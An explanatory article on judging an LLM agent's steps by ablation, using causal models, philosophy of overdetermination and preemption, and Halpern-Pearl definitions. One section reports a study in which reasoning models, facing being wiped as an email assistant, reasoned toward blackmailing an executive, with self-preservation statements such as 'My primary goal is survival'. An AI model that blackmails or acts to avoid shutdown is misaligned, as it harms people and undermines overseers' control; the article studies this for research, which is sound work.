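# When removing an agent's step misjudges its credit: redundancy, preemption and unnatural ablations

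## What is being tested when a step is removed from an agent's run?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model picks an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, reads what comes back, and picks the next. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for these agents, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns per task. It cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Often the only feedback comes at the end, for example when software tests pass or fail. Training on that feedback requires some way to judge which steps contributed to the result, which is called the credit assignment problem. One way to check an assignment of credit is to remove a step from the run and see whether the result changes.

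### Trajectories, policies and step credit

A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the observations they returned, ending in an outcome score. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the observation that came back (the contents of a file, an error message) and y is the outcome score, between 0 and 1. The agent chooses each action from a state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the whole message history up to that point. The policy is the rule, here a language model, that gives a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. Because the program draws each action at random from those probabilities, two runs of one agent on one task can differ.

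Step credit is the share of the final outcome that a method assigns to one step. A score that arrives only at the end applies to the whole run. If a training method gives every step an equal share, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. One way to learn a better division from data is return decomposition, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proposed in *RUDDER* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict the final return at every point in a sequence, then credited each step with the change in the prediction when that step was added. They tested the method on artificial tasks and Atari games, well before today's language-model agents existed.

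This kind of credit measures what a step contributed to a prediction, not necessarily what it contributed to the outcome. Zhang treats both learned predictors and language-model judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against real interventions or continuations. The judges' past results are a reason for caution. Shah reports that the best step-level accuracy was about 14% on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for locating the step that made a run fail.

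### The check, and how it can disagree with the credit

*The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, distinguishes two ways to find out what a message was worth: predict the value of an alternative, or execute the alternative. An ablation executes it. The term covers any intervention that deletes a step or puts something else in its place, to see whether the outcome changes. The usual summary of the result is the leave-one-out effect, the outcome of the original run minus the expected outcome with one step ablated:

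leave-one-out effect of step k = y − E[y with step k ablated]

The effect is 1 if a run succeeded (y = 1) but always fails without step k, and 0 if it succeeds just as often without the step. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, define a step's local contribution by the same difference. They rank such evidence above signals of intermediate progress. They also rank it above tracing which information fed which decision, because a step can feed a later decision without changing the task's outcome.

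Researchers already use such tests to repair and train agents, as in two preprints. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) start from failed runs. They replace one step with a proposed correction, recompute the steps after it, and hold the step responsible if any of three proposals turns failure into success. On three of their four benchmarks, they used a model to predict the result instead of doing a real rerun. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from successful runs. They delete a step, along with any later actions that become impossible without it, replay the rest, and label the step redundant if the task still succeeds. During training, a successful run loses reward in proportion to its share of steps labeled redundant, so a wrong label can teach an agent to stop doing something it needed to do.

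Suppose a credit method gives a step a large share of the credit for a success, but the run still succeeds when that step is removed. The method may have overrated a step that did nothing. Or the step may have contributed to the success, and the ablation didn't show this because something else in the run could do the same job. We can't tell which from the credit share and the ablation result alone.

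Usefulness scores and ablations disagree fairly often. In the preprint *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 1,000 questions that each required several searches. For every document the agent read, they measured how much that document by itself improved the answer of a reader model with no search history. They then deleted the document, reran the agent from that point, and measured the change in the final answer, the next search and the number of turns. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between a document's usefulness to the reader and the effect of deleting it was −0.026, which is almost no relation.

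In 35.7% of the observations the document looked useless to the reader, and yet its removal hurt the agent. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. A passage naming Linda Lingle as that governor contained no party, so the reader could do nothing with it, but without the name the agent could not run the search that found the answer. Here the usefulness score was wrong. (The scores for usefulness to the reader were skewed, and the paper cautions against resting too much on the headline percentage.)

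Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the label "redundant evidence" for the reverse case, where a document helped the reader but deleting it did not hurt the agent. Using this label presumes that the deletion measured the document's credit correctly. It may have, for instance if the agent already knew the fact in the document. But the outcome would also stay the same if the agent had relied on the deleted document and a second document stated the same fact.

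Ablation can also make an unnecessary step look necessary. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, goes back to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. If only the walk back is deleted, the run fails because the agent is still in the bathroom, even though neither the trip to the bathroom nor the walk back was needed.

Wen and colleagues' method also cannot test whether a step that only gathers information was necessary. It replays the later actions as recorded, and a recorded action works whether or not the agent ever obtained the information that led to it. They therefore mark all such steps as necessary by default, which they justify by saying that these steps are few in the two environments they used, ALFWorld and WebShop. The default would apply to considerably more steps in research or debugging, where much of an agent's work consists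 of looking things up.

### An agent's run as a structural causal model

Saying exactly what an ablation changes, and what it leaves alone, takes a model of the run. The standard tool is a structural causal model: a set of variables, with equations that give the value of each one in terms of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its illustration, with equations that include

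Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Exogenous variables, such as whether anyone presses the igniter, get their values from outside the model. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. When the gas level is 3 (high), the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If we then intervene to set the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because the intervention changes the flame's effects but not its causes.

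Randomness enters through the exogenous variables. Each equation takes an extra random input, often called noise, and once every noise term has a value, the equations determine everything else.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, write a coding agent's run in this form. Slightly simplified, their equations are:

- Action: Aₜ = the option k with the largest value of log π(k | Sₜ) + Gₜ,ₖ
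- Observation: Oₜ = Environment(Aₜ, Uₜ)
- Next state: Sₜ₊₁ = Update(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ)
- Outcome: Y = Score(final state)

Uₜ is noise in the environment, such as a server that sometimes times out. The equation for the action restates the policy. Gₜ,ₖ is a random number drawn separately for each option from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Adding each option's number to its log-probability and choosing the option with the largest sum selects each option exactly as often as the policy would. Writing the action this way puts all the randomness in the agent's choice into G, separate from the policy.

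In these terms, ablating step t means replacing the equation for Aₜ with something else. Earlier variables keep their values, but later ones may change because the altered history feeds into them. Whoever designs the test decides how freely the agent may choose its later steps. Shah reruns the agent many times after each intervention and reports a distribution of outcomes, because a random policy can produce different outcomes after the same intervention.

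Comparing logged runs that happened to contain the step with logged runs that did not takes less compute than rerunning the agent, but it can fail badly, as Zhang shows with a small counterexample. A hidden fair coin determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every logged run succeeds. In one possible world, action 1 always works, while action 0 works only when the coin comes up 0, which is the only time the agent takes it. Action 1 is then better by ½ on average. In another possible world, the roles are swapped and action 1 is worse by ½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs can tell whether action 1 is better or worse.

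The problem in that example is that the coin influences the agent but is not recorded in the log. He and colleagues prove that if the log contains everything the policy conditions on, and the noise in its choices is independent of the rest, the agent's randomness works like a small randomised trial at each step. This holds only for actions the policy has some chance of taking. It also fails when an agent compresses its history to save space, because the discarded text becomes a hidden influence. They also tested 100 actions with three repetitions each, and their environment gave the same observation each time an action was repeated. But Shah notes that the output of commercially hosted models varies even at settings meant to remove randomness.

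### The effect in one run and the average effect

The noise terms also help to separate two questions about causes that are often confused. One is general, such as whether smoking increases the chance of lung cancer, an example from *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026). The other is about a particular case, such as whether one man's smoking caused his tumour, and a yes to the general question does not settle it. An event that caused an outcome in a particular case is an actual cause. Halpern and Pearl's theory in *Causes and Explanations* (2013) assesses actual causes for a single setting of the exogenous variables.

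For an agent, the corresponding contrast is between a step's effect in this run, given the luck this run had, and its average effect over runs. The two can differ greatly. Suppose an agent sends every request to a server twice, and the first attempt fails one time in ten while the second always gets through. The second attempt raises the success rate from 0.9 to 1, so its average effect is 0.1. But its effect in any single run is either 1, if the first attempt failed, or 0, if the first attempt succeeded.

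An average can also be more or less local. The step effect that He and colleagues define is

θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y with Aₜ = a′ − Y with Aₜ = a | the run up to step t − 1]

which holds the past of one run fixed and averages over everything that might follow. The leave-one-out effect mixes the two kinds of quantity, since its first term is the result of a single run and its second is an expectation. Luck in the original run counts in full, while luck in the ablated runs averages out. Putting the same luck on both sides means inferring the noise behind the original run and using it again, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does for single pieces of text.

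Estimating the expectation takes many reruns. He et al. replayed eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 file-finding tasks, and the step effects were still too weak to estimate reliably. So an unchanged outcome over a handful of reruns is fairly poor evidence that a step had no effect.

### A port number with two sources

None of this noise is needed to make an ablation misleading, as a case small enough to work by hand shows. An agent must write the correct port number (the number that directs network traffic to the right program on a computer) into a settings file. It can read a config file or query the documentation. Either gives the port for certain, and a guess is never right. Let C = 1 if the agent reads the config file, D = 1 if it queries the documentation, and Y = 1 if the number it writes is correct. Then

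Y = max(C, D)

At its first step, the policy reads the config file with probability 0.8 and otherwise does something uninformative, such as listing an unrelated folder. The run has two versions, and the agent read the config file in both.

In version A the agent does both lookups before it writes.

In version B, the agent reads the config file and never queries the documentation, but it would have queried it with probability 0.9 if the first step had returned nothing useful. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then D = 1 when C = 0 and U < 0.9, and D = 0 otherwise.

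Version A needs no probabilities. Removing one lookup leaves the other in place, so the outcomes follow directly from the equation for Y:

| Lookups removed in version A | C | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Config file | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out effect of each lookup is 1 − 1 = 0, but the effect of removing both is 1 − 0 = 1. Assigning credit by single ablations would therefore give neither lookup any credit, although the agent needed at least one of them to write the right number. The default that Wen and colleagues apply to information-gathering steps would mark both as necessary, which is also wrong, since the agent could have skipped either one. Philosophers call the pattern in version A overdetermination and the one in version B, where an unused backup was available, preemption.

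## Why can a step that did the work make no difference when removed?

Judging a step by taking it away applies an old philosophical idea about causes. In 1973 David Lewis proposed to explain causation through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his definition of causal dependence. For two distinct events c and e that both occurred,

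e causally depends on c if and only if, had c not occurred, e would not have occurred.

Under the simple counterfactual test, c caused e exactly when e depends on c in this way. Collins gives the stock example in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*: if Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, the bottle wouldn't have shattered, and that seems to be just what it takes for her throw to be a cause.

Lewis also held the past fixed until just before c and let only what follows change. An ablation does the same when it keeps every step before step k. For events that involve chance, Lewis later required that e would have been much less likely without c. The leave-one-out effect is similar, since for a successful run it equals 1 minus the chance of success without the step.

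Lewis himself did not accept the simple test, because he held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. Hall writes in *2 concepts of causation* that every counterfactual theorist he knows of accepts that dependence is enough, while very few still think a cause requires it. So if an ablation shows that an agent's success depended on a step, the step was a cause of that success, but if it shows no dependence, the step may still have been a cause.

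### Overdetermination and preemption

The simple test fails when several events occur and each would have caused the effect without the others. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) uses Lewis's term for this, redundant causation.

In overdetermination, the redundant events play equal roles. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. If either throw is removed, the other rock still breaks the bottle, so neither throw counts as a cause under the simple test. Andreas and Günther (2022) draw the same pattern as a diagram of three neurons, in which two fire together and either alone would have excited the third. Version A of the port-number example has this structure, with the config file and the documentation in place of the rocks.

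In preemption, only one of the events causes the effect and the other is a backup. The backup can drop out early or late.

In early preemption, something stops the backup before it gets going. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and assassin B holds his fire when he sees assassin A pull her trigger. Similarly, suppose Billy is ready to throw his rock but puts it down when he sees Suzy throw hers. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. Version B is a case of early preemption because reading the config file keeps the agent from querying the documentation. The backup is harder to see here than when Billy is holding a rock, because the log of version B contains no sign of a second lookup. The backup exists only as the probability that the policy would have queried the documentation after a failed first step.

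In late preemption, the backup also runs, but it arrives after the effect has happened. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's hits first, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle was. Schaffer quotes a similar case from Wesley Salmon, in which a stray bullet shatters a window just before a well-hit ball would have. An agent would produce this pattern if it sent both lookups at once and wrote down whichever port number arrived first, so that the later answer changed nothing.

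Lewis's own answer to preemption was his 1973 definition, on which c causes e if a series of events leads from c to e and each event depends on the one before it. Suppose assassin A's bullet is already in the air, which it would not be if she had not taken aim. The dictator's death depends on the bullet, because by now assassin B has given up. So a chain runs from A's aim to the death, but not from B's.

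Chains do not help with late preemption. Billy's rock is close behind Suzy's throughout its flight, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's rock. Agents raise a similar difficulty even where the preemption looks early. In version B, the natural link in the chain is the appearance of the port number in the agent's message history. But if the number vanished from the history just before the agent wrote the settings file, a capable agent might notice and query the documentation after all. Unlike assassin B, who has given up for good, an agent can go back for another source as long as it has turns left.

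Chains of dependence can also credit a step that deserves none. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a paper on interpreting neural networks, repeats a well-known case in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so a chain makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. By the same reasoning, if a coding agent breaks a file, notices and repairs it, breaking the file would get part of the credit for the agent's success. Later formal definitions fix the simple test in other ways.

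### Is each duplicate a cause, or only the pair?

Nearly everyone agrees about who broke the bottle in the preemption cases. Overdetermination is more contentious, and Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about it. Schaffer distinguishes individualists, who hold that Suzy's throw and Billy's throw each caused the bottle to shatter, from collectivists, who hold that only the two throws together did. The simple test leads to collectivism, because the bottle survives only if both throws are missing.

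Schaffer defends individualism, partly by arguing that each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Knowing that Suzy threw is enough to predict that the bottle will break, and "because Suzy threw a rock at it" is a good answer to why it broke. If she had thrown harder, it would have broken differently. If this were vandalism, a judge would hold each thrower responsible. In overdetermination, an unbroken physical path also runs from each rock to the bottle. Schaffer points out that most theories have come to settle preemption by looking for such a path, which the real cause has and the backup lacks.

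He also asks where the pair of rocks would get its power if neither rock caused anything alone. A collectivist could answer that each rock contributes part of the force, but each part was enough to break the bottle. He thinks some of collectivism's appeal comes from wording. People tend to think of nine causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but of only one when the same men are described as a firing squad. He argues that individualists can explain the single cause by our habit of picking out one cause to talk about, while collectivists have no comparable explanation for why people think of nine.

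The main opposing argument comes from D. H. Mellor, who held that a cause must make its effect more likely. Suzy's throw fails this requirement because Billy's rock was already certain to break the bottle. Schaffer replies that preemption already refutes the requirement. Suppose a vandal with a weak arm throws a rock at a window, so a vandal with a strong arm doesn't throw. The weak throw made a broken window less likely, but if the rock does break the window, the weak throw caused it. Likewise, an agent might try a quick fix that works 50% of the time when it would otherwise have done a rewrite that works 90% of the time. This choice lowers its chance of success by 40 percentage points, but if the tests pass, the quick fix still made them pass.

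*What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) argues against some philosophers who deny that overdetermination ever happens. They hold that a full enough description always shows both causes to be necessary, since the bottle would have shattered slightly differently with one rock missing. Schaffer objects, borrowing from Lewis, that such a fine description makes almost everything a cause, including a hound baying in the distance during a murder. Similarly, if we scored an agent's run by its exact wording instead of by whether it passed, deleting nearly any step would have an effect, because almost any change to the message history alters some later word.

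An individualist would say that each of the two lookups in version A was a cause and that the ablations missed both. A collectivist would say that the two zeros are correct, but that the pair deserves a credit of 1, which single ablations miss because they never remove both lookups together. Neither view supports the conclusion that the lookups did nothing.

Schaffer's argument from unbroken paths is harder to apply to an agent than to rocks. When two sources in the message history give the same port number, the log doesn't show which one the model relied on. If the model relied only on the config file, version A was actually a case of preemption.

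Part of the disagreement may be verbal. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that this literature uses two concepts of cause and that philosophers need to keep them apart, but it doesn't take a side on which one they should be after. An ablation measures the difference a step makes to whether the run succeeds, and a lookup can contribute the port number to a run without making that difference.

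### Steps that look idle

Several kinds of step can have a leave-one-out effect at or near zero in a successful run:

| Kind of step | Example | Leave-one-out effect | Did it contribute to this success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two lookups return the same port | 0 for each | Each did, or only the pair (disputed) |
| Step with an unused backup | The agent would have found the port elsewhere | Small if the agent usually recovers | Yes |
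| Step restated later | The agent writes its plan out twice | 0 if the second copy remains | Yes, if the second copy came from the first |
| Check that passed | A test run on a correct patch | 0 | No, but it would in some other runs |
| Irrelevant step | Listing an unrelated folder | 0 | No |

A step can have more than one duplicate. Schaffer mentions that engineers build in redundancy on purpose, for example by holding up a roof with ten columns when any five would do. Removing any one column leaves the roof standing, so a test that removes one column at a time gives all ten a score of zero. Likewise, if an agent collects ten search results when any five would have answered the question, removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero.

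A restatement differs from a duplicate because it gets its information from the original step. Suppose the agent reads the port number at turn 3 and copies it into a summary at turn 10. Deleting turn 3 but keeping the summary unchanged removes only one copy of the number, so the measured effect of turn 3 is zero even though the summary got the number from there. If the agent writes the summary again after the deletion, the number will be missing unless the agent finds it again.

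A check that passed is a different matter, because its zero is correct for the run in question. Suppose that 10% of an agent's patches (changes to the code) are wrong, and that running the tests catches 90% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the agent always repairs what the tests catch, and that testing never harms a correct patch. Then the average value of the test run is

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

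Out of 1,000 runs, 900 have a correct patch and succeed with or without the check. The patch is wrong in the other 100. The check catches the fault in 90 of these, which succeed only with the check, and misses it in 10, which fail either way. The success rate is therefore 99% with the check and 90% without it.

As with the doubled server request, though, the average doesn't describe any single run. The check has no effect in 900 of the 990 successful runs, so deleting it from successful runs would make it look redundant about 91% of the time. An agent that learned from those labels to skip its tests would fail in 10% of runs instead of 1%. The deletion correctly shows that the check made no difference in those 900 runs, but it is a mistake to use that result to decide whether to test in the next run, when nobody knows yet whether the patch is correct.

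The config lookup in version B is like Suzy, who broke the bottle while a backup stood by. The check that passed is like Billy, who was still holding his rock. Both steps can score close to zero, but only the lookup contributed to the result of its run.

### Recovery as a backup

Preemption should be common in the runs of a capable agent. When a file is missing or a search fails, a good agent tries something else, so many of its steps have a backup even if nobody planned one.

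Let r be the recovery rate, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds anyway after losing a step. For a successful run,

leave-one-out effect = 1 − r

In version B the agent recovers 90% of the time, so the config lookup gets a credit of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The lookup gets less credit when the agent is better at recovering. For example, two agents could produce the same successful run, word for word, even though the weaker one would have recovered from a failed lookup 20% of the time and the stronger one 99% of the time. The lookup would return the same port number in both runs, but its credit would be 0.8 in the weaker agent's run and 0.01 in the stronger agent's.

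Longer time limits have a similar effect. If the agent has k further chances to find the port, and each succeeds independently with probability q, it fails only if all of them fail:

leave-one-out effect = (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.5, the effect is 0.5 if the agent has one more chance and about 0.06 if it has four. Raising the turn limit therefore lowers the credit of the early steps without changing what those steps did.

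The value of 0.01 correctly measures how much this agent's success rate depends on the lookup, but it is badly wrong as a measure of the source of the port number, which came entirely from the config file.

Small effects are also easy to miss. With a recovery rate of 0.9, ten reruns without the lookup will all succeed about 35% of the time, and the lookup will then seem irrelevant. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 reruns, or 299 if the recovery rate is 0.99.

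### Evidence from removed sentences

The clearest measurements of removed material reappearing come from the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. In the preprint *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a test scenario in which a model works as an email assistant at an invented company. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. At each sentence, they cut the text and had the model generate 100 new continuations from that point.

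Their basic measure of a sentence's importance compares continuations that keep the sentence with continuations that open with a sentence of different meaning. The outcomes are sorted into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. KL divergence then measures how far apart the two distributions of outcomes are, with zero meaning they are identical. All the categories of sentence scored about the same on this measure, so sentences that made a plan seemed to matter about as much as sentences that described the situation.

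But a model can write the same thing again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues added a measure called resilience. After removing a sentence, they searched the new text for its closest match in meaning. If the match was close enough, they cut the text at that point, regenerated the rest and repeated the search. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survived. They then recalculated importance using only continuations where the content never came back.

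Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing their content barely changed the outcomes, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten the executive with exposure, were harder to remove and had larger effects once removed. The basic measure did not show this difference. This is what one would expect if a model tends to restate its important steps after losing them, because a single removal then understates the effect of the steps that matter most.

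Some of the measured effect of planning sentences probably comes from how the continuations were selected. Macar and colleagues picked out those in which the plan happened not to return, rather than preventing it from returning, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. In many continuations that never again mention a plan to blackmail anyone, the model has switched to a different course of action, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the removed sentence.

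Removing a sentence about survival may not remove the self-preservation motive, because the prompt could still supply it. The prompt describes the coming shutdown and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. Macar and colleagues describe their self-preservation result as a null finding and say that it does not settle whether self-preservation plays a role. They also studied only a few specific scenarios, and sentences of reasoning are easier to regenerate than a tool call that returns new information.

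### Evidence from deleted documents

*Bridge Evidence* comes closer to the lookup example. In this study, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted documents one at a time from a search agent's results. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten documents per search.

The median effect of deleting a document on the answer, the next search and the number of turns was zero. On average, the answers were slightly better without the document (by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the agent took 0.13 more turns. An agent that usually recovers, with some extra searching, would produce results like these. But individual results varied widely, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report a control in which they replayed the search with nothing deleted, so it's hard to say how much of the variation came from the deletions.

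Documents labeled redundant, which helped the separate reader model but which the agent could lose without harm, made up only 2.2% of observations. The study's example is again the question about the governor of Hawaii. The agent had read in its first search that Linda Lingle was a Republican, so deleting another passage about her party from its third search changed nothing. The label seems fair for the later passage. But the earlier passage might get the same label, because if it were deleted, the later one would still state her party. The study never deleted both passages at once.

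The larger group is the 61% of observations labeled "genuinely useless", in which the document did not help the reader and its deletion did not hurt the agent. If the agent had found two passages that named Lingle but not her party, neither would have helped the reader, and the agent could have lost either one without harm. Both would count as genuinely useless, although the agent needed at least one of them to know whose party to look up. The 61% may therefore include duplicates, and single deletions cannot show how many.

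### The same problem inside neural networks

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have also found redundancy. They often switch off one component, such as a neuron, and see how the output changes. In 2023, Wang et al. and McGrath et al. both reported self-repair in language models, where other components take over some of the work of the one switched off.

Mueller argues that tests of single components will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient alone. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts the names of countries. Either input pushes the third neuron close to its maximum, and the two together push it only a little further. Switching off one input therefore hardly changes the third neuron's output, so a researcher might conclude that neither input matters. Such tests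 may also miss some kinds of information more often than others, because a network could store some kinds more redundantly.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that the contributions of components usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. The contributions of an agent's steps are less likely to add up this way when the score is pass or fail. If one source already gives the agent the correct port number for the settings file, a second source adds nothing to the score.

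Mueller also says that single ablations reveal the active component in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but if it makes up for all of it, the output stays the same and the ablation misses the active component too. Removing the config lookup in version B has a small effect because the agent fails to recover one time in ten.

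The thorough remedy would be to test every combination of components, which Mueller considers impractical for networks. It is equally impractical for long agent runs, since a run of 64 steps has 2,016 pairs of steps and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. Mueller suggests building combinations greedily, each time adding the component that helps most, and also testing the opposite change by switching on a component that was off.

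For version A, the test in the opposite direction starts from a run with neither lookup, in which the agent writes the wrong port. Adding either the config lookup or the documentation query alone turns the failure into a success. Each lookup now has an effect of 1, whereas deleting it from the original run gave 0. But to set up that starting run, the tester must already know that the two lookups belong together.

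## How do formal definitions of causation treat redundant steps?

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual test, which checks whether the outcome depends on an event, but let the tester fix or change other variables first. The resulting setting of those variables is called a contingency. In version A of the port-number example, the agent both read the config file and queried the documentation. Under the contingency that it never queried the documentation, getting the right port number depends on reading the config file.

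Contingencies need limits, because a tester who is free to change everything else can make the outcome depend on almost any event. Halpern and Pearl published definitions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a modified one in 2015. The 2005 and 2015 definitions differ mainly in which contingencies they allow.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition, clause by clause

The 2015 form is the simplest to state. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, set it out for sequences of actions. Slightly simplified, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

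- Occurrence: the events in X and the outcome all happened.
- Dependence: there is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would have been different if the variables in X had taken some other values while those in W kept their actual values.
- Minimality: no smaller part of X meets the conditions of occurrence and dependence.

The random draws stay as they were in the original run.

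In version A, neither lookup passes the test alone, because the other still supplies the port number, and holding the other at its actual value doesn't change that. Removing both changes Y to 0. The pair is therefore the cause, and it is minimal because neither lookup passes alone. Halpern calls each lookup a part of that cause.

In version B, the agent read only the config file. Suppose this was one of the 90% of runs in which it would otherwise have queried the documentation. What happens without the config read depends on what else stays as it was:

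| Held as in the original run | Documentation | Number written | Y without the config read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queried | Correct | 1 |
| No documentation query | Not queried | A wrong guess | 0 |
| No documentation query, and the number written | Not queried | Correct, copied from the original run | 1 |

The definition requires only that the outcome depend on the step under at least one contingency. With the documentation query held at "did not happen", the outcome depends on the config read, so the config read is a cause. In the other 10% of runs, the agent would not have queried the documentation anyway, so the outcome depends on the config read with nothing held fixed, and the config read is again a cause.

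This avoids penalizing an agent for recovering well, because the lookup is a cause no matter how often the agent would have recovered without it. The table also shows why the choice of fixed variables matters. If the number written is also held fixed, as when Wen and colleagues replay recorded actions, the config read once again appears to have no effect.

The 2005 form also lets the variables in W take values they did not have in the run. In version A the tester may therefore set D to 0, and then Y depends on C. Each lookup becomes a cause by itself, which is the individualist's answer, while the 2015 form is closer to the collectivist's. Both forms give the same result for version B, because the run contained no documentation query.

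Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, consider the 2015 answer to cases like version A only partly correct, because they think each event should count as a cause and the pair should too. They also find the minimality clause odd. If a forest fire needed both a drought and a lightning strike, each passes the test alone, so the clause prevents the two together from counting as a cause. By the same rule, two lookups are jointly a cause when either would have been enough, but not when the agent needed both.

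### When the agent ran both lookups but used only one

In the agent's version of late preemption, it sends both lookups at once and copies the port number that arrives first, here the config file's. If the model contains only C, D and Y, the run looks exactly like version A, and the 2015 form makes the pair the cause. Separating the two cases takes extra variables for which value the agent used:

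Used config = C

Used documentation = D × (1 − Used config)

Y = max(Used config, Used documentation)

Halpern and Pearl modeled Suzy and Billy's rocks in the same way, with a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. In this run, "Used config" is 1 and "Used documentation" is 0. If we set C to 0 and hold "Used documentation" at 0, Y becomes 0, so the config lookup is a cause. Removing the documentation query doesn't change the outcome, no matter which other variables we hold at their actual values. The query can't be part of a larger cause either, because any set that includes it and passes the test contains a smaller set that passes without it.

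The 2005 form needs an extra condition to reach this verdict, because the outcome does depend on the documentation query once the tester sets C to 0. Roughly, the condition requires that the event still be enough for the outcome when the variables between the event and the outcome have their actual values. The agent never used the documentation's number, and if that fact is held fixed, the query is not enough to put the right port in the settings file.

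Another way to include this information is to make the outcome more detailed, as Lee and Bareinboim (2026) describe in the technical report *Productive Actual Causation*. In their example, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and Alice's arrives first. If the server's policy is to keep the first file it receives, only Alice's request caused what is on the server. If the last file overwrites the first, only Bob's did. If the server merges the files, both did. But if the outcome records only whether the server holds some file, all three policies have the same equation as version A, and both requests count as causes under each policy.

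An agent could likewise keep the first answer in its notes, overwrite it or store both. The number in the settings file shows which source the agent used only if the sources gave different numbers. When the numbers are the same, as in version A, the tester has to get the value of "Used config" from somewhere other than the log.

### Sufficient sets and degrees of responsibility

The NESS test for redundant causes, which Richard Wright developed for tort law in 1985, starts with a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome, rather than with the removal of the event. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of such a sufficient set, meaning that the set would not have been enough without it. Lee and Bareinboim use a formal version by Sander Beckers, in which a set is sufficient if the equation gives the outcome whatever the values of the variables outside the set.

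In version A, reading the config file guarantees the correct port number whatever the value of D. Removing the config read leaves an empty set, which doesn't guarantee the correct port number. So the config read is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the documentation query. The config read also passes the test in version B. For events further from the outcome, Beckers requires a chain of events leading to the outcome, in which each event passes the test as a cause of the next.

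These definitions sort events into causes and non-causes, but training needs a number. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed one in 2004:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. Each lookup in version A needs one such change, the removal of the other lookup, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. With n interchangeable lookups, each gets 1/n.

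In these cases the degrees add up to 1, but they don't always. If an agent collects ten search results and any five would have been enough to answer the question, five others must be removed before the answer depends on any given result. Each result therefore gets 1/6, and the total is about 1.67. If an agent needed both of two steps, each gets 1 and the total is 2. A training method that used these degrees as shares of a fixed reward would have to rescale them.

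In version B, the degree depends on which variables one counts. Triantafyllou and colleagues count every variable in the contingency, including those held at their actual values. The degree is then 1/2 if the agent would have queried the documentation and 1 if it would not, which averages to 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. This is well above the leave-one-out effect of 0.1, but the backup still lowers the degree.

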